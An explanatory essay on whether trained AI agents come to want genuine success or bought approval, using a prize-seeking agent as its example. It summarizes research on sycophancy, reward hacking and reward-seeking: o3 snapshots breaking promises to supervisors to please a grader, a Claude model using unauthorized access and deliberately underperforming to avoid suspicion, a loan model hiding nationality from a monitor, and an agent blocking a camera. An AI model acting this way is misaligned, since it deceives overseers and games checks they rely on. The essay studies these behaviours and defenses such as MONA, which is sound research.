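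Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The laboratory's value of 0.1 to the agent in the illustration supports only the first claim, about what would be useful. Supporting the second claim also requires information about the costs and the agent's other values, and supporting the third requires much more.

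However, a history condition does not give an agent scruples like Thorstad's. The prize goal rules out paying the judges, but not robbing a bank to pay for the laboratory. If winning the prize is all the agent wants, its only reason not to rob the bank is the risk of getting caught. Thorstad's example is therefore more reassuring about an agent with many values than about an agent with a single goal, however carefully engineers have worded that goal.

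He replies that we shouldn't expect advanced systems to have such a crude understanding of what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize an unacceptable shortcut when asked about it, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do if such a shortcut were available in the middle of a long task and nobody asked about it.

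An agent that wants honors or friendships has another reason to stop short of catastrophe. An honor requires judges who could have refused it, and a friendship requires a friend who is able to leave. If the agent killed or enslaved everyone, nobody would be left whose esteem was worth anything. An agent that wants an achievement, such as climbing a mountain, lacks this reason because it can succeed without other people.

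A goal that depends on the free judgment of a few people gives little protection to everyone else. A prize might need only five jurors, and a friendship needs only one other person. The prize-seeking agent could keep its jurors safe and comfortable and take resources everywhere else, like Bostrom's agent that cares about only one small volume of space. The jurors could hardly judge freely if they knew this, but the agent might not tell them. To rule out such a plan, the goal would have to include much more detail about the conditions under which a jury is free.

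### How far back the exclusion reaches

Most of the disagreement is about which payments in a prize's history the goal excludes. Every prize has some payment in its history, even if only for the winner's food. A contestant may have paid a juror, or a publicist who impressed the jurors. Earlier, she may have paid the assistants who did the experiments, the company that built her instruments, and the university that taught her chemistry.

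If the goal rules out only payments that influence the jury, resources are still useful for nearly everything else. The path condition rules out only these payments, so Bostrom's prediction still holds almost entirely. If the goal also rules out hiring others to make the discovery, money can still buy instruments, training and free time. A stricter goal might rule out instruments too, as some climbers refuse bottled oxygen, and the agent would then want resources mainly for preparation, protection and checking.

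An exclusion reaching all the way back would in a sense make resources worthless, but only because nothing would count as success. Every AI agent runs on electricity that somebody paid for, so the agent would score 0 whatever it did. It would have no reason to seek resources, avoid them, or do any chemistry.

A goal gives an agent a positive reason to stay poor only if it excludes even the distant effects of gaining resources, but not every resource the agent has ever had. For example, it could allow the resources the agent started with but count no prize the agent won after acquiring more. In the illustration, accepting a fortune would then lower the agent's chance of success from 0.2 to 0, and giving the money away would not restore it. The agent might still persuade a rich admirer to build a laboratory and let it work there, unless the goal also excluded the use of other people's resources.

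A goal that leaves an agent no use for further wealth is much more restrictive than the goal of earning a prize. Nobody thinks less of a chemist's discovery because she once inherited a house. An honor, as ordinarily understood, excludes payments that replace the judges' reasons for giving it, and an achievement excludes payments that replace the person's own work, but both allow her to spend money on becoming a better chemist. An engineer who wants an agent to have no use for further wealth therefore has to add that limit separately.

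## Whether training would produce the goal or a substitute that can be bought

Engineers rarely write a modern AI system's goals as a formula. They train the system by rewarding some behavior and not other behavior, and its goals, if it has any, come from that training. So even engineers who know exactly which history condition they want must still find a way to train an agent to adopt it.

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores what the agent does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model. It scores the signs of success it can detect, which may not match actual success. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

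Approval has the same weakness when used as a training signal. Suppose a grader rewards an agent whenever a jury admires its work. The agent can do excellent work or find out what the jurors like to hear. If both succeed equally often, they earn the same reward, and training does not favor the first. The engineers may hope for an agent that wants to earn admiration and get one that wants admiration from any source, which is a substitute, just as a medal without the honor is.

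### How a habit spreads

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a formal way to measure the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research is an organization that tests AI systems for deception. A separate paper from the previous month, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it relates the spread of a trait to the reproductive success of the animals that have it. In training, reward takes the place of offspring. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

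change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose an agent flatters the jury in 20 percent of its attempts. It wins 60 percent of the time when it flatters and 40 percent when it doesn't. The average reward is 0.44 and the covariance is 0.032, so the share of flattering attempts rises by about 7 percentage points, to 27 percent. After ten such rounds it is above 90 percent. But if flattery and honest work win equally often, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 20 percent.

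*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on small language models, using artificial traits whose correlation with the rewarded quality varied. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait can therefore spread because it happens to accompany good work, even if the grader never rewards the trait itself, though a trait that no response displayed could not spread.

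This makes the model's starting point important. Geodesic, a research group that studies what models are like before heavy reinforcement learning begins, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early advantages grow. By that stage, a language model has been trained on a lot of both flattery and honest criticism, so either flattering or criticizing honestly could get the early advantage.

### Flattery that works

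The best-known example of bought approval in language models is *sycophancy*, meaning flattery or agreement that wins approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that, according to the newsletter article *Reinforcement Learning 101*, endorsed wrong answers and repeated users' opinions back to them. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users can give a thumbs-up because the answer was correct or because they enjoyed being agreed with.

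In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

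These are older models, and companies have worked on the problem since. But the participants' ratings explain why it is hard to remove. A company that trained its next model on such ratings would reward the flattery, although none of the raters meant to encourage it. An earlier study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes rate a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and so do the models that companies train to predict people's preferences.

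Sycophancy alone is weak evidence of what a model wants. A model might flatter people to please them, or just because training has made flattering sentences more likely. To find out whether training produces an agent that pursues approval, researchers have to look at what the model does when approval and the intended task conflict.

### Siding with the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. *Reward hacking* is doing something the designers did not intend that nonetheless earns a high reward. *Reward-seeking* is working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. An AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game instead went round in circles collecting points. That was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model may notice that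 it could cheat on a coding test, guess that the grader would catch it, and write honest code. It is then seeking reward without hacking, much like the juror who votes for the best work only because she fears exposure.

A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do the job behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company style guides. One copy's documents implied that the grader liked one way of writing code and that users liked the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code the way its grader supposedly liked, the model was following the grader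 rather than the users. The researchers conveyed the preferences through training rather than in a prompt because a capable model might recognize the test.

They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single run of reinforcement learning aimed at capability, with no safety training. On 14 coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leaders and against a fictional European regulation. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and the leaders. So the later snapshots had not just become more responsive to anyone whose wishes they had read about.

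In a second test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
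|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9 percent figure is as worrying as the 87 percent figure, because the late snapshot nearly always kept its word in that condition but apparently did so because it expected to benefit from honesty. An examiner who saw only that result would have thought the late snapshot more honest than the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

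Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. For one coding habit, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For a weaker cheater based on the model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The method did less well on a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They suspect that this training only partly worked.

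The o3 evidence comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that a company would add before release. Training a model on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. Still, the difference between the early and late snapshots is large. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, such as later snapshots learning the documents better, but found none that accounted for it.

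Other models have behaved in ways that resemble secretly buying a prize, where the buyer has to be a plausible winner. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on an early version of its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

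The measure does not show whether a reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Once the grader lost its power, a model that wanted approval for its own sake might try to take control of the grader, while one that wanted it as a means would no longer have a reason to please anyone.

### Candy and chess

Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems described earlier, argued in a 2022 essay that "reward is not the optimization target." On his view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the agent need not want the reward or even represent it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example based on Turner's essay, in which an AI that earns rewards for cleaning up may simply acquire the pattern of grabbing trash whenever it sees some in front of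 it, without any reference to reward in that pattern.

MacIntyre's example of a young chess player illustrates the same point. An adult pays a child in candy to play, but the child may come to care about chess. If AI training sometimes works like this, an agent rewarded for winning prizes through good chemistry could come to care about the chemistry, or about deserving the prize, and get just as much reward without ever thinking about its grader. But it matters how the agent won. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a model of training in which a well-rewarded action strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of other motives. Under this model, an agent that won its early prizes by charming jurors would come to care more about charming jurors.

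Højmark and colleagues accept, citing Turner, that a model can earn high rewards without representing its grader. So the disagreement is mainly about how often training produces each kind of agent. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that this depends on how varied the training is. A rule such as "grab trash" earns reward only where there is trash, whereas "find out what the grader wants" earns it in almost every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can be very rare at first and still dominate if the training is varied enough. Van der Weij and colleagues similarly predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments.

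These are predictions from simplified mathematics, and one attempt to repeat the main experiment has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get their invented documents right, had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents had not worked well. The result is still some evidence that reinforcement learning does not always make models seek reward. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including how much training they had, and two models are too few to tell which difference matters.

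Even if Turner is right that a particular agent does not want reward, its goal might still be a poor one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking. So we cannot conclude that an agent wants to earn anything just because it does not want reward.

### Knowing the difference in words

Language models can already explain the difference between an earned honor and a bought one, such as why a chemist who bribed the jury doesn't deserve her prize. Thorstad argued of GPT-4o that this sort of understanding makes wildly mistaken goals less likely. He also discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. A language model can explain why that is a mistake. Thorstad expects wrong generalizations to become rarer as systems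 train in a wider range of situations.

This is a good argument against expecting crude substitutes. An agent that understands honors is unlikely to confuse winning a Nobel Prize with owning a gold disk. An agent probably also needs this understanding to have the better goal, because it could hardly want to earn something if it had no concept of earning.

But the same understanding also helps an agent that only wants approval. An agent that wants to bribe a jury discreetly has to know what the jurors would regard as a bribe. The grader's approval is also much harder to distinguish from the intended goal than a heap of keys is, because it accompanies success in nearly every training task. Højmark and colleagues point out that wider training may not expose a reward-seeker, because a competent one will score just as well in the new situations.

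The o3 experiment contains an example of a model understanding what its developers wanted without adopting it as a goal. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the late snapshot recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished task. It planned to promise the supervisor not to use the tool and then use it, called this "explicit deception," and carried out the plan.

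According to an article in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, models' reports about their own preferences are hard to trust because a reward-seeking model may give the answer evaluators are likely to prefer. The article recommends observing what models do in realistic situations where the test is not obvious.

### Approving each step in advance

One way to make bought success less attractive is to stop rewarding success. *MONA* describes a training method from Google DeepMind whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. If rₜ is the reward at step t and the task has T steps, the credit for an action at step t is, leaving aside any discount for delay:

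rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA counts only the immediate reward and a supervisor's approval, Aₜ:

rₜ + Aₜ

The supervisor judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see the outcome. The agent can still follow long plans, but it learns only those whose steps make sense to the supervisor at the time.

The researchers compared the two methods in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, so its code passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' tests.

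In the second setting, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and an automatic monitor detected almost nothing. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

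The third setting was a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks for double the reward, but the MONA agent pushed in one.

In all three settings the MONA agents got the same feedback as the ordinary ones, and nobody had to detect the cheating. But these demonstrations are small, and the two with language models had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. The benefit also depends on not basing approval on outcomes. When the researchers based approval of a loan summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the smuggling came back.

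MONA would block some purchases by the prize-seeking agent. Suppose the agent befriends a juror's brother by letter in March, finds him a well-paid job in June and wins the prize in December. Ordinary training would reinforce every step that led to the prize, including the letter. Under MONA, the reward for the letter depends only on what the supervisor thinks of it in March. She will give it little reward if she sees no point in it, and she can refuse to approve it if she sees that it is a step towards buying the prize.

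The method stops training from rewarding long schemes to win over the jury, but the agent can still buy the supervisor's approval in a single step. *MONA* states that the method cannot cure sycophancy, because an answer that flatters a user earns approval at once. The agent also keeps an incentive to make the supervisor believe that its next action will turn out well. She could ask it to explain each action before she decides, but the explanation gives it another chance to persuade her of something false.

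The method also changes the agent's incentives without installing a history condition. An agent that already wanted to win by any means, perhaps because of earlier training, could still bribe the jury, and MONA's developers say that removing the incentive does not guarantee good behavior. They also expect the method to reduce performance. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to expert players, and a supervisor who approved only moves she understood would probably have discouraged it. An agent trying to earn a chemistry prize may face the same difficulty, because prizeworthy discoveries often begin with an experiment that looked pointless to everyone else.
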